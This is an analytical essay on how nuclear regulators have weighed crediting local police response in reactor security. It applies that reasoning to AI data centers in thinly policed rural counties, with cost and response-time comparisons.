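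*Crediting Options for Operator Actions and Law Enforcement Response* (Doane, 2019) ended the bounding time when operators could start their work, while the NRC's 2025 definition ends it when they have finished. If police clear the way after five hours and connecting a pump takes another hour and a half, the bounding time is five hours under the first definition and six and a half under the second. Only the second can be used to judge whether the pump would be running before the fuel overheats.

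Doane, then the NRC's highest-ranking staff member, proposed standard bounding times based on how quickly tactical teams could reach each plant.

| Expected police response time | Bounding time from police response alone | Bounding time if attackers also weaken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours or less | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| More than 2 hours | 10 hours | 8 hours |

The staff began with the FBI's estimates of response times and added time for teams to assemble, plan and carry out a mission. It assumed the officers would know little about the plant and would face attackers more capable than those they usually train for. As a result, even when police could arrive within two hours, the staff allowed at least four more hours before relying on them. Assuming that an attack ends when a tactical team arrives is much more optimistic.

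Doane recommended using the standard times only to choose scenarios for mock attacks. If a target set took 12 hours to lead to core damage and the site's bounding time was six hours, the NRC would not test it in a mock attack. The operator would still have to list it, and inspectors would still review its protection in other ways.

The paper also described two strategies that could have let operators change their defenses. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, wanted each site to calculate its own bounding time from a tactical plan that the site and the police had agreed on and practiced in drills. The staff's alternative was a sliding scale that gave a site a shorter bounding time if it planned and trained more with its police. Police help inside the plant's buildings would require more preparation than help on the land around them.

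The staff did not pursue the sliding scale because it would take the most work and operators seemed unlikely to adopt it. It is probably the most useful of these ideas for planners at other kinds of sites, since it ties credit most directly to what the police have shown they can do.

### Eight hours alone, or less with police

The staff's next proposal, SECY-20-0070, went to the commissioners in July 2020. A redacted version is public as the NRC's *Technical Evaluation of the Security Bounding Time Concept* (2021). *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-20-0070* (Hanson, 2020) summarizes the proposal. By default, a reactor would have to be able to defend itself for eight hours. The staff based that figure on plants' existing protection, how much the attackers were expected to weaken, and the extra help likely to be available by then. An operator could apply for a shorter, site-specific bounding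 time by showing that police, or a program for recalling its own staff, would help sooner.

A shorter bounding time reduces what the guards have to protect on their own. A hypothetical plant has three target sets and obtains a bounding time of six hours.

| Target set | Time to core damage | With the eight-hour default | With a six-hour bounding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | Guards must protect it | Guards must protect it |
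| B | 7 hours | Guards must protect it | Operators could act in time |
| C | 12 hours | Operators could act in time | Operators could act in time |

The operator could now change how it defends B, and perhaps use fewer guards. But the benefit depends on an engineering estimate. If B really led to core damage after five and a half hours instead of seven, help would arrive half an hour too late. Doane noted that the NRC had no standard method for this calculation and that the staff had seen operators' results vary.

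The security rule requires an operator to be able to defeat the design basis threat "at all times". The staff took this to mean that, even after eight hours, police could contribute to the defense but the operator remained responsible for it. By 2022 the eight-hour standard was part of nonpublic NRC guidance, according to *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (Dorman, 2022).

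### What the commissioners disagreed about

In their votes on the 2020 proposal, three commissioners disagreed little about whether operators could count on police help. They differed mainly over whether the NRC needed to change anything to allow it and who should check the results.

Chairman Svinicki voted no because she thought the existing rules already allowed plants to count on outside help. In *Chairman Svinicki Comments on SECY-20-0070* (2020), she argued that the staff had taken the key sentences out of context. In the 2007 statement, the NRC was responding to members of the public who wanted plants to be self-sufficient because poor roads and communications could keep help away, and it said only that the capabilities of outside responders were beyond the scope of that rule. She read the 2009 sentence as a description of what plants could do, not a requirement. That same year, the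 NRC also rejected the view that a plant's own staff must defend it without additional responders.

Hanson voted yes. He considered giving sites credit for police help a major departure from past practice that the NRC had to explain to the public. He supported an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads its existing regulations, because the public could comment on it without the cost and delay of a full rulemaking. He also wanted each operator to get a license amendment before using a shorter bounding time, so that the NRC could examine the police force's capabilities and the core damage calculation.

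Wright (2021), in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-20-0070*, partly agreed with Svinicki but saw value in a clear public statement. He wanted the interpretation to take effect immediately, with comments afterwards. Operators would then use the existing process for changing security plans, which requires an amendment only if a change makes the plan less effective.

Svinicki was probably right that replies to public comments are a weak basis for a ban. But operators had been planning without police, so the change would matter even if the rules had always allowed it. I find Hanson's position on amendments the most persuasive in the debate, because without advance review, the company that saves money on guards is also the first to judge whether the police are good enough to replace them.

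### From an interpretation to a proposed rule

The commissioners approved the reinterpretation on June 6, 2024, almost four years after the staff proposed it. In January 2025 the NRC published a proposed version that would let operators count police through a site-specific bounding time, based on tactical plans developed with the agencies involved. Its approval process was closer to Wright's than to Hanson's. An operator would need advance approval only if the change made its security plan less effective, and would otherwise report the change within two months.

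A separate proposal for advanced reactors went further. It would let an operator have fewer than ten armed responders on site, or none, and rely on police or on armed guards based elsewhere. To qualify, the operator would have to show that radiation doses from a release after an attack would stay below those the NRC uses to judge reactor sites. Dorman explained that many advanced designs hold less radioactive material and would release it more slowly.

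In return, the operator would have to delay attackers long enough for those forces to arrive. It would have to offer police regular training, including practice against mock attackers with the capabilities of the design basis threat. It would also need substitute measures for times when the police could not fully respond. The staff called this last condition novel because the existing rule on substitute measures covers only faulty equipment and systems. On June 18, 2024, the commissioners approved the proposal for publication (Herrera, 2024, *Staff Requirements*), and the NRC (2024) published it that August.

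In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors. Applicants under Part 53 can follow the ordinary reactor security rule or a newer one for plants with security built into the design. The NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Requirements for Physical Protection of Licensed Activities* (2026) covers the newer rule.

The June 2026 proposal would extend the choice of security rules to new applicants under the older licensing frameworks. In the ordinary rule for existing plants, the NRC would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let each operator determine how many it needs. Under the proposed section 73.55(k)(5), an operator with the commissioners' prior approval "may entirely rely on law enforcement or other offsite armed responders". Partial reliance would not need that approval, but the operator would have to describe it in the security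 plan and keep a technical justification.

Either form of reliance would come with conditions:

- The site must provide enough delay for outside responders to interrupt and neutralize the design basis threat.
- No single failure may remove the site's ability to neutralize the attackers.
- The operator must have substitute measures for times when outside responders are absent or below strength.
- The operator must give responders information about the plant and make periodic training available.
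- The operator's performance tests must cover all the armed responders it counts, including police.

The single-failure condition would be hard to meet in a thinly policed county. A single serious crash could occupy both deputies on duty and leave a plant that relied on them with nobody to respond. The operator would need a second force that could arrive in time, or some armed responders of its own.

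The proposal would also let some plants have fewer guards without relying on police. A plant would be exempt from most of the reactor security rule if a design basis attack could not cause a release above the dose values, even with nobody intervening. That is a sounder reason to have no armed force than a sheriff's promise to help, because the plant's physical design does not depend on who is on duty.

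| NRC position | What the site must do itself | What police can count toward |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2009 rules, as the NRC applied them | Defeat the design basis threat | Nothing, although the NRC expects them to help |
| 2020 staff proposal | Defend itself for eight hours, or for a shorter approved time | A shorter bounding time |
| 2025 proposed interpretation | Justify its own bounding time and keep overall responsibility | A site-specific bounding time |
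| 2024 advanced-reactor proposal | Show that an attack would have limited consequences, and provide enough delay | All of the armed response |
| June 2026 proposal | Provide delay, substitute measures and protection against a single failure | Part of the armed response, or all of it with prior approval |

The comment period on the June proposal closed on July 27, 2026. A final rule can differ from a proposal, so operators should check the current Code of Federal Regulations before relying on any of these terms.

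### Testing the case for credit

The "best efforts" argument is mainly about whether officials are willing to help. Doane explained that the emergency planning rule presumes officials will generally follow a plant's emergency plan. They can reasonably be expected to be just as willing during an attack, but that doesn't increase the number of deputies on duty.

The argument for counting on police is much stronger when the defenders can hold out for eight hours. The invented site can hold out for 35 minutes, which gives a tactical team only a 0.03 chance of arriving in time. With eight hours, the EASI formula gives a chance above 0.99, and neighboring agencies and state police would also have time to come. But reactors get much of that time from guards who fight back. The NRC's confidence in police therefore doesn't apply to a site with only a fence and a steel door unless the site also has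 the means to hold out.

The claim that attackers weaken over time has the same limitation. Doane argued that attackers lose people, use up supplies and may have to fight the police. The two-hour reduction in the standard times rested on the judgment of the staff's experts, and the paper acknowledged that, on rare occasions, mock attackers had grown stronger during an exercise by taking the plant's weapons and equipment. At an unguarded substation, nobody would wear the attackers down before the police came, so a planner there should assume that they stay at full strength.

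Cost is the clearest argument for letting a site count on police. Dorman cited a staff estimate that the minimum number of armed responders adds about $5 million a year to a reactor's operating costs. Filling ten posts takes about 42 people, so that is roughly $119,000 per person. An operator that replaced half of those people with police could save around $2.5 million a year and spend some of it on barriers and on training deputies.

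The official estimates don't isolate the savings from relying on police. The NRC expects the whole June 2026 package to save about $45 million to $52 million a year, but that includes savings from changes to drug testing and other programs. For the advanced-reactor proposal, the staff calculated a net saving of about $80,000, so the measured savings alone were a weak argument for it.

Police would not have to meet the training standards that apply to a plant's guards. The 2025 interpretation applies those standards only to the operator's own employees and contractors, and the June 2026 proposal has a similar exemption. At a public meeting in 2018, the FBI stressed that familiarization and training are not substitutes for each other. Familiarization teaches officers about a plant's hazards and what they would need to do there, while training lets them practice under realistic conditions. A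 sheriff's deputies might therefore count toward a plant's defense after a tour and a briefing, even if they had never practiced fighting there.

The NRC can't order deputies to train, but it could bar sites from counting on those who don't. The June proposal goes partway toward this by including police in the performance tests. If a sheriff refused to take part, the operator presumably couldn't count his deputies toward the site's defense.

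The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, opposed any further credit for police and wanted operators to remain solely responsible for defeating the design basis threat. That policy makes accountability clear, because the NRC can penalize an operator whose guards are unprepared but has no power over a sheriff. Supporters of credit can reply that the operator stays legally responsible however much credit police get, but the operator still can't control how many deputies are on duty.

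Some NRC staff also had doubts, warning in 2019 that operators could eliminate target sets on paper by assuming that, after the bounding time, workers would take actions they might never take. Others thought clear guidance and inspections could prevent this. Dorman listed further difficulties, including that police know little about the plant or the design basis threat and that an operator has limited influence over police decisions.

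Several NRC staff members wrote a nonpublic dissent in 2022 about the risks of relying on police at advanced reactors. According to the public reply in the NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors Proposed Rule*, the staff disagreed about how significant the remaining risks were, but even the dissenters agreed that the proposed conditions would adequately protect the public. The dissent is therefore evidence that police and guards are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that no site should rely on police.

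A companion NRC document with the same title contains a public dissent about a different problem. One staff member objected to using radiation doses to decide which plants qualified and to letting human actions replace protective features in the design. The NRC replied that the doses were a test of the design, not an acceptable exposure for the public.

### Who tests the defense

The NRC has tested reactor defenses every three years with mock attacks, in which a trained team plays the attackers and the plant's guards try to stop them. Dorman called these exercises a critical tool and expected that the NRC would have to modify them for plants that relied on police. In 2026 the agency decided that by 2028 it would phase out the mock attacks it leads.

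Operators also run their own exercises. The June 2026 proposal would still require each plant to hold at least one full mock attack a year, but would cut the required smaller tactical drills from four to two. Each member of a shift would have to take part in a full exercise every three years instead of every year. The NRC reasons that training programs are mature and that full exercises take the most resources.

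Those reasons may hold for a guard force with years of test results. They are less convincing for a plant that has just replaced some of its guards with deputies, because the old results show little about how the new force would perform. An operator running its own test also has a financial interest in passing. Other kinds of sites have the same conflict of interest when they test an agreement with the sheriff, and can reduce it by having someone from another company or police agency design the mock attack and judge the result.

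### Canada and Germany

Before September 2001, Canada's nuclear power stations depended on outside police for armed response. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national regulator, then required armed responders on site, and 2006 amendments to the Nuclear Security Regulations made this a lasting requirement for high-security sites. Operators must still arrange for an outside police force to provide reinforcement. The regulator acted because it saw a greater threat, not because police had failed to stop an attack on a Canadian reactor, so the change does not show how well police perform.

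In Germany, the operator's barriers, alarms and guards had to delay attackers until the police could take over. This works best when the government plans the site's defenses and the police response together, so that the required delay matches what the police can do. The NRC can set the delay at an American plant but not the number of deputies on duty. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, so its approach now matters mostly for stored spent fuel, where the heavy casks provide much of the delay.

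### Choosing a degree of reliance

Operators outside the nuclear industry can adapt this reasoning to decide whether to defend a site themselves, hold out until police arrive, or only detect intruders and call for help.

1. Decide what harm to prevent and how soon it would happen. Damage to equipment may not cause serious harm right away. Suppose a hypothetical pumping station supplies a town that has 12 hours of water in its tanks. On a bad night, police would need five hours to clear the station, and a crew could then connect a portable pump in three. The bounding time is eight hours, which leaves four to spare. Police would be much too late to save the original pumps, but the town would keep its water. The portable pump has to be somewhere the attackers are unlikely to reach. If the tanks held only six hours of water, the plan would fail by two hours.

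2. Work out what happens if no police come. Assume that the attackers in the design basis threat finish everything they set out to do. If the operator could tolerate that loss, perhaps because it has spare equipment and nobody else would be harmed, it can reasonably just detect and call.

3. Add the police who would come on a bad night. Use the 90th percentile response time for a force large enough to win, and count only capabilities that records or tests have shown. At the invented site, two deputies take 35 minutes at the 90th percentile and would usually lose to four people with rifles. The operator should give them no credit against that group, though it can give them some against burglars.

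4. Remove one source of help at a time. Take away the sheriff's office, then the main telephone line, then the bridge on the fastest route, and see whether the plan still works. Suppose the sheriff has nobody free 16% of the time, and neither does the next county. If their busy periods were unrelated, both would be unavailable about 2.6% of the time. A snowstorm would probably occupy both, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

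5. Choose substitute measures, such as bringing in armed guards or shutting down a vulnerable process, before a shortage of deputies makes them necessary. A measure that takes six hours to arrange won't help with a shortage that lasts four.

6. Choose the degree of reliance from the results.

| Result | Degree of reliance | What to count police for |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can tolerate the loss, or restore service before serious harm | Detect and call | Clearing the site and investigating |
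| The loss would be serious, but the site can hold out until a strong enough force arrives, even if one source of help fails | Hold out until police come | Interrupting and neutralizing the attack |
| The loss would be serious, and the site cannot hold out that long | Defend the site with its own armed force, or change the site so that an attack does less harm | Backup |

7. Have someone else approve the choice. The NRC would require prior approval for a reactor that relied entirely on outside forces. A private operator can ask for a similar review from its board, its insurer or the customers who would suffer from an outage, and should show them the response records and test results as well as the agreement. The reviewer should not be the manager whose budget benefits from having fewer guards.

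## Large data centers in thinly policed counties

A large AI data center is a campus of warehouse-sized buildings full of specialized chips, with its own substation, cooling plant and backup generators. Its operator normally only detects intruders and calls for help. This was less risky when most data centers were in suburbs with big police departments, but developers now plan many of them in counties where two deputies may be the entire night shift.

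### Where the new campuses are going

According to Darbro, writing for the University of Chicago, 67% of planned US data centers are in rural areas and 39% are in areas that have none today. The 67% figure probably overstates the share with thin policing, since a rural site can still be ten minutes from a large suburban sheriff's office. A separate problem is that police in areas without data centers have no experience protecting them.

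In spring 2026, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted to advance a 40,000-acre data center project, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. If the site were square, the fence around its 62.5 square miles would be nearly 32 miles long. On a campus that large, the alarm operator has to give deputies a gate number as well as an address, and the drive inside the fence adds to the response time.

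Meta is building its Hyperion data center at Holly Ridge, a town of fewer than 2,000 people in Richland Parish, Louisiana (parishes are Louisiana's counties). Governing's *Rural Louisiana Roadways Fractured by Data Center Boom* (2025) put the cost at $27 billion. Meta has since announced it will expand the site to 5 gigawatts, according to WBRZ's *Meta expands plans for Richland Parish data center* (2026).

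No public list seems to match planned data centers with the police agencies that would serve them, so national figures are the best guide to what a typical rural site can expect. Just over half of US sheriffs' offices had fewer than 20 sworn deputies in 2016, too few to keep five on duty around the clock.

### What sheriffs and chiefs say they lack

Many sheriffs say they are short of staff. At the National Sheriffs' Association's 2026 conference, speakers asked attendees at a packed session whether their agencies were still understaffed, and almost all of them raised a hand, according to R Street Institute's *The Policy Agenda Sheriffs Are Ready For*. The session was about rebuilding the workforce, so it probably attracted sheriffs with vacancies to fill.

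Police chiefs and sheriffs may also lack information about planned data centers. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026) describes how nondisclosure agreements, opaque ownership and fast approvals can hide even the basic features of a project until officials have made the major decisions. The sheriff of Cass County, North Dakota, said he had gone to a few town hall meetings as an interested citizen to find out how big a proposed project would be (Coen, 2026, *Cass County Sheriff talks security at A.I. data center discussions*). Hiring and training a deputy can take most of a year, so a sheriff who learns about a project late may still be short of people when construction starts. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (Goldenberg, 2026) calls for including police chiefs and sheriffs in discussions about data centers, and for the industry to help them plan and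 train.

Growth can also strengthen a police force. In the Times Republican's *How can a data center help a police department?* (2026), the police chief of Altoona, Iowa, describes an expanded department and a new public safety building. But Altoona is a suburb of Des Moines, with many more potential recruits and nearby agencies than a remote county has.

### Threats and attacks so far

The incidents below range from war to ordinary theft. The main sources are the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), Oladimeji's *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center* (2026), the Associated Press and the Miami Herald.

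| Date | What happened | Kind of incident | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2026 | Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Military attack | American Security Project |
| April 6, 2026 | Someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" | Armed attack on an official's home | Associated Press |
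| April 2026 | Federal prosecutors charged a Texas man over an alleged firebomb attack on the home of an AI company's chief executive | Attack on an executive's home | Counter Extremism Project |
| May 2026 | The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned, citing death threats over a 1.4-gigawatt project | Threats | Miami Herald |
| July 31, 2026 | Burglars took copper wire from a data center construction site in Loudoun County, Virginia | Theft | Oladimeji |

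The two violent attacks in the United States were on people's homes, which lack a data center's fence and cameras. Such attacks could still reduce the police protection available to a site. If a county commissioner receives a credible threat, the sheriff may post a deputy outside the commissioner's house, and that deputy could be half of a small county's night shift.

Physical attacks on US data centers themselves are harder to document. The American Security Project, a think tank, writes that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, but it gives no place or date, so planners shouldn't treat the claim as established. In a better-documented case, a Texas man pleaded guilty in 2021 to planning to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. Investigators stopped him after he tried to get explosives from an undercover FBI employee,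 long before anyone had to respond to an alarm.

Police intelligence reports describe a broader threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in late 2025 an intelligence center run by Philadelphia police judged that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centers. A similar center in Northern Virginia warned that anti-government extremists had carried out "pre-operational planning" against data centers and other infrastructure, according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*. These warnings concern intent and don't show that anyone was close to attacking. Tom's Hardware criticized one leaked report for grouping different ideologies, ordinary concerns and social media trolling together.

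Online threats are equally hard to interpret. The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that follows political violence, identifies physical sabotage of data centers as the most frequent threat in online discussion of AI. But according to the Counter Extremism Project, the center's earlier survey found that the hundreds of threatening posts it identified were a small fraction of the discussion.

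Most opposition to data centers is lawful, and much of it succeeds. Local opponents blocked or delayed projects worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. Even heated meetings are mostly a matter for ordinary policing. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports arrests of residents at public meetings, and Coen mentions recent violence at a city council meeting in Memphis. The sheriff in North Dakota said his office's job was to stay neutral and keep people safe. An operator's agreement with the sheriff should reflect those priorities, with separate procedures for a crowd at the gate and for intruders inside the fence. Otherwise, the alarm operator may describe a protest in a way that makes deputies expect a gunfight.

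In *Terrorism Threat to Data Centres* (2026), the British reinsurer Pool Re considers it highly likely that a terrorist attack on a data center would come from one person or a small cell using a simple method, such as fire or a vehicle. That assessment is for the United Kingdom, where guns are much scarcer than in the United States, so a US operator should also plan for an attacker with a rifle.

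Attackers might also avoid the data center itself. In a 2026 analysis in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage warns that better protection of the main facilities may push attackers toward substations, cooling systems and contractors, according to a summary by the Counter Extremism Project. Attacks on the power grid are better documented. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a review of fifty years of attacks on US infrastructure, cites a government count of 163 direct physical attacks on the grid in 2022, including vandalism, up 77% from the year before. A campus operator therefore needs to know who watches the substation that supplies the campus, and whether the sheriff would treat an alarm there as part of an emergency at the data center.

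### What construction does to a deputy's workload

The first effect on local police comes from construction traffic, years before the servers are running. Around Hyperion, police recorded 64 crashes between January and mid-September 2025, compared with nine in all of 2024, according to records described in Governing. The monthly rate rose about tenfold. Traffic on the highway in front of the local school rose less, from 1,817 vehicles on a day in February 2022 to 5,224 on a day in July 2025. The comparison is rough, because each count covers one day at one spot, but it suggests that the extra traffic was also more dangerous, and one truck driver told a deputy that he had never had a driver's license.

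If a hypothetical county had the same 7.5 crashes a month and each took a deputy two hours, they would take up 15 hours a month, about 2% of one round-the-clock post. Crashes on this scale wouldn't use up a sheriff's budget, but they tend to happen while trucks are running, and a bad one can occupy every deputy on shift and block the two-lane road to the site.

Construction traffic takes up deputies' time even when there are no crashes. Richland Today (2026) reported that Richland Parish deputies stopped dump trucks bound for the Meta site in January 2026 with the help of federal immigration agents, who arrested two drivers. In Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, the sheriff's office added patrols on a village's main road after residents complained about speeding data center trucks, according to TMJ4's *Data center dump trucks reroute around Fredonia after resident speeding, noise complaints* (2026).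 The sheriff also passed the complaints to the developer, and the trucks began taking a detour around the village. Developers can agree to a detour before the first truck arrives, at no cost to the county.

There is less evidence on crime. The sheriff's office in Storey County, Nevada, told 2 News that growth was the biggest reason for an increase in calls around the Tahoe-Reno Industrial Center, a huge business park whose tenants include data centers. The office also said that it now had more resources and training to look for problems, which would raise recorded crime even if nothing else changed. Its examples were a drunk driver and the theft of two semi-truck trailers. Like the copper theft in Virginia, the trailer theft is stronger evidence of the risk of keeping valuable goods on site than of misconduct by construction workers.

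Construction workers at a large data center far outnumber its permanent staff. Meta expected about 5,000 workers at the peak of the Louisiana project and 500 permanent employees, although it now plans more than 1,000 permanent jobs. A sheriff who justifies extra deputies by the number of calls will probably lose them when construction ends and calls fall. By then the campus will be full of expensive equipment and worth attacking, so an agreement to pay for deputies should continue after construction.

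### What companies have paid for

Data centers can bring a county substantial tax revenue. More than 200 facilities in Northern Virginia generate over $1.2 billion a year for their county and its schools, according to a column published by the National Association of Counties (NACo). The column mentions a deputy's salary as one use for the money. Tax breaks can shrink the benefit. In El Paso, Texas, Meta received an 80% reduction in property taxes for 35 years, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026).

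Some companies also make direct payments. Brookings describes an agreement in which the data center company QTS pays Cedar Rapids, Iowa, $18 million over 18 years, or $1 million a year. If the city spent it all on police, at the hypothetical rate of $80 an hour, each year's payment would keep one deputy on duty around the clock and leave about $300,000. Google's agreement there is for $400,000, apparently per year, for 15 years, which would cover a little over half the cost of that deputy post.

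Brookings doesn't describe any of this money as reserved for police. In Richland Parish, Meta plans to invest more than $1 billion in local infrastructure such as roads, water and wastewater systems, and increased tax revenue has paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000, according to WBRZ. WBRZ's account of Meta's local spending doesn't mention any money for deputies. Private arrangements with sheriffs may exist elsewhere, but even in a county that becomes rich from a data center, the sheriff has to compete with schools and roads for the money.

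A county that wants a developer to pay for deputies should ask before it approves the project. Kassir, writing about agreements on electricity, notes that a community's leverage falls sharply once a developer has its approvals and the utility has committed to supply power. The same is probably true of policing. In many places, existing industrial zoning allows data centers, and a county may have little power to add conditions. West Virginia prohibits counties from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", The Regulatory Review reports. A sheriff there can still ask for money, but the county presumably can't make approval depend on it.

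### How the attacker's aim changes the value of late help

At a data center, how late is too late depends on what the intruders want.

| Attackers' aim | When the loss becomes final | What police can still do if they come late |
|---|---|---|
| Steal copper or equipment | When buyers have scattered the goods | Recover the goods and arrest the thieves |
| Wreck as much as possible | Gradually, hall by hall | Save the halls the intruders haven't reached |
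| Disable one vital part, such as a transformer | As soon as they break it | Search the site and protect the repair crew |
| Occupy the site or take hostages | When someone gets hurt | Surround the building and negotiate |
| Steal model weights or customers' data | When a readable copy leaves their reach | Make arrests, but not undo the copying |

Police can still help after a theft even if they arrive many hours late. In the Loudoun County case, they found about $100,000 worth of stolen wire in a rental truck the day after the burglary.

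Police can also limit the damage after sabotage begins if it proceeds slowly. Suppose a campus has ten halls, and intruders reach the first one 20 minutes after the alarm and then wreck a hall every ten minutes. If six officers are in position 50 minutes after the alarm and defeat the intruders, they save seven halls. A tactical team that takes 90 minutes saves three. A planner who defined success as protecting the first hall would count both responses as failures, although the difference between losing three halls and losing all ten could be billions of dollars.

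Suppose the intruders want only the storage drives in that first hall, which hold an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. They leave 30 minutes after the alarm, too soon for either force to stop them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. If the thieves can read the drives and send a copy to someone else, arresting them the next morning will not get the weights back.

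Employees and remote hackers, though, can copy weights without breaking in, and they may not set off a physical alarm. In surveys cited by the American Security Project, breaches by insiders were five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. Getting deputies to the site faster would not reduce most of this risk.

### What existing rules require

No general federal rule requires a US data center to have armed guards, a minimum delay or an agreement with the police. Data centers are not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the United States designates, each of which has a federal agency responsible for it. According to the American Security Project, there is also no general federal requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centers. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, sets physical security requirements, but they apply only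 to commercial services that host federal systems. The CIP-014 standard may not cover the substation that feeds a particular campus.

Operators don't have to report physical intrusions either, according to the American Security Project, so the public record of attacks is probably incomplete.

CyberScoop reported that some witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on April 29, 2026, suggested making data centers a critical infrastructure sector of their own. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said the present framework offered no "clear, unified approach", according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A new designation would mainly decide which agency coordinates with the industry and would not add deputies to county patrols.

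The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress on May 7, 2026, would require a strategy for defending data centers and the communities around them. The office of Rep. Subramanyam, the bill's sponsor, says the strategy would also consider the security of transmission and water infrastructure. Some of his constituents live within 100 feet of a data center. As described, the bill calls for recommendations from the Department of Homeland Security, which operators could presumably ignore. Until Congress does more, customers and insurers have more influence than the federal government over how a site defends itself.

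### Comparing remedies at the example site

The hypothetical site is a small data center whose only alarm is a contact switch on its steel door. When the alarm goes off, the intruders have ten minutes of work left, but deputies need 25 minutes to arrive. The owner can pay the county for two more deputies stationed near the site, move the first alarm out to the fence, or do both.

The funded post cuts the response time to 12 minutes by removing the three-minute wait for a free unit and shortening the drive from 12 minutes to two. The post needs two deputies because a deputy alone would have to wait for a second car.

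The table uses the earlier assumptions about timing and each force's chance of winning, and treats six armed guards as equal to six officers.

| Remedy | Delay after alarm (minutes) | Response time (minutes) | Chance of arriving in time | Overall chance against two burglars | Overall chance against four people with rifles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Funded post of two deputies | 10 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
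| Alarm at the outer fence | 35 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Funded post and fence alarm | 35 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Six armed guards on site and fence alarm | 35 | 4 | More than 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The fence alarm protects the site much more than the funded post does, and it is mostly a one-time cost. The post costs about $1.4 million a year at $80 an hour. If the owner can afford only one, it should buy the alarm. Adding the post afterwards makes the site very safe against burglars but still vulnerable to the group with rifles, because the two deputies who now arrive in time would usually lose.

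The 0.98 chance also depends on the deputies always being there. If the sheriff calls them away 20% of the time, and the response goes back to 25 minutes while they are gone, the overall chance of arriving in time falls to 0.94. With only ten minutes of delay, the same absences would cut it from 0.33 to 0.27.

Detecting intruders before they reach the fence would help further. Suppose a camera or ground radar spots people half a mile out, and they need ten minutes to walk to the fence. The intruders then have 45 minutes of work left, and even the original 25-minute response has a 0.90 chance of arriving in time. But the operator has to decide whether the people on the camera are intruders or hunters. It could call the sheriff when they turn toward the fence after dark and accept an occasional wasted trip, but a few wasted trips a week would soon wear out the sheriff's goodwill.

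Building closer to where deputies usually patrol gives a similar benefit without any payroll. At 50 miles an hour, they reach a site five miles closer six minutes sooner. With the fence alarm, a 19-minute response gives a 0.91 chance. Developers choose land mainly for power and price, and moving a site five miles may put it on the wrong side of a transmission line. But when two parcels are equal on both, developers could use the sheriff's dispatch records to choose between them.

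The best remedy for stolen weights may be one that doesn't involve police. An operator can encrypt the weights in storage and keep the keys in a device that erases them when alarm staff confirm an intrusion. If erasure takes a minute and the thieves still need ten minutes to reach the drives, the keys will almost certainly be gone before they get there, provided the system works. A ten-minute delay is therefore enough, though it would be nearly useless if the site depended on deputies.

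Key erasure has weaknesses that a planner should test:

- A server needs readable weights to run the model, so the system must also shut down the machines and clear their memory.
- A false alarm stops the work. The operator should hold spare keys at another site and be able to restore service within hours, or its staff will hesitate to press the button.
- An insider may have access to the keys, or to a second copy of the weights that the system doesn't cover.
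- Erasure does nothing for the building, the equipment or the people inside.

An onsite armed team is the only remedy in the table that gives the site an even chance against the four people with rifles. Staffing six posts would take about 25 people and cost roughly $3 million a year, based on the NRC staff's estimate of about $500,000 a year for each armed post at a reactor. The guards might also shoot a copper thief or a protester who had climbed the fence, a risk the table doesn't show. An operator that expects demonstrations at its gate has good reason to worry about this risk.

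### Can most data centers rely on the police?

The argument that most large data centers can rely on outside police starts with the small number of known attacks. The US incidents so far suggest that a lone attacker or a few burglars are much more likely than an armed team. A site with an early alarm and a reasonable police response can deal with burglars, and it can tolerate the small chance of something worse if customers' work can move to other sites. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) described the outages from the drone strikes on Amazon's facilities as temporary. A cloud company that can recover from a military strike can probably also recover from an attack by one gunman. Encryption also makes a stolen drive worthless to an ordinary thief.

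The case for relying on outside forces is convincing for data centers that store websites, business records or other work with copies in several places. An armed force at each one would cost a lot and might well hurt more people than it saved.

The argument that an operator can shift work to another site is much weaker for a campus that does a large share of one company's AI work. The American Security Project reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply and that about 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, so the operator may not have enough spare chips elsewhere. Full duplication would solve the problem, but it requires buying a second set of power equipment, cooling and chips. An operator that claims it could shift its work should have to name the backup site and show a successful trial with that much load.

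The low number of attacks is also less reassuring for data centers that hold the most valuable models. Angry individuals carried out the past attacks, but a foreign intelligence service might want to steal model weights, which a vandal would not know how to use. Such a service would probably try hacking or recruiting an employee before it sent armed people. But as operators improve their defenses against hackers, physical theft becomes more attractive, and a remote campus in a county with two deputies is an easy place to attempt it.

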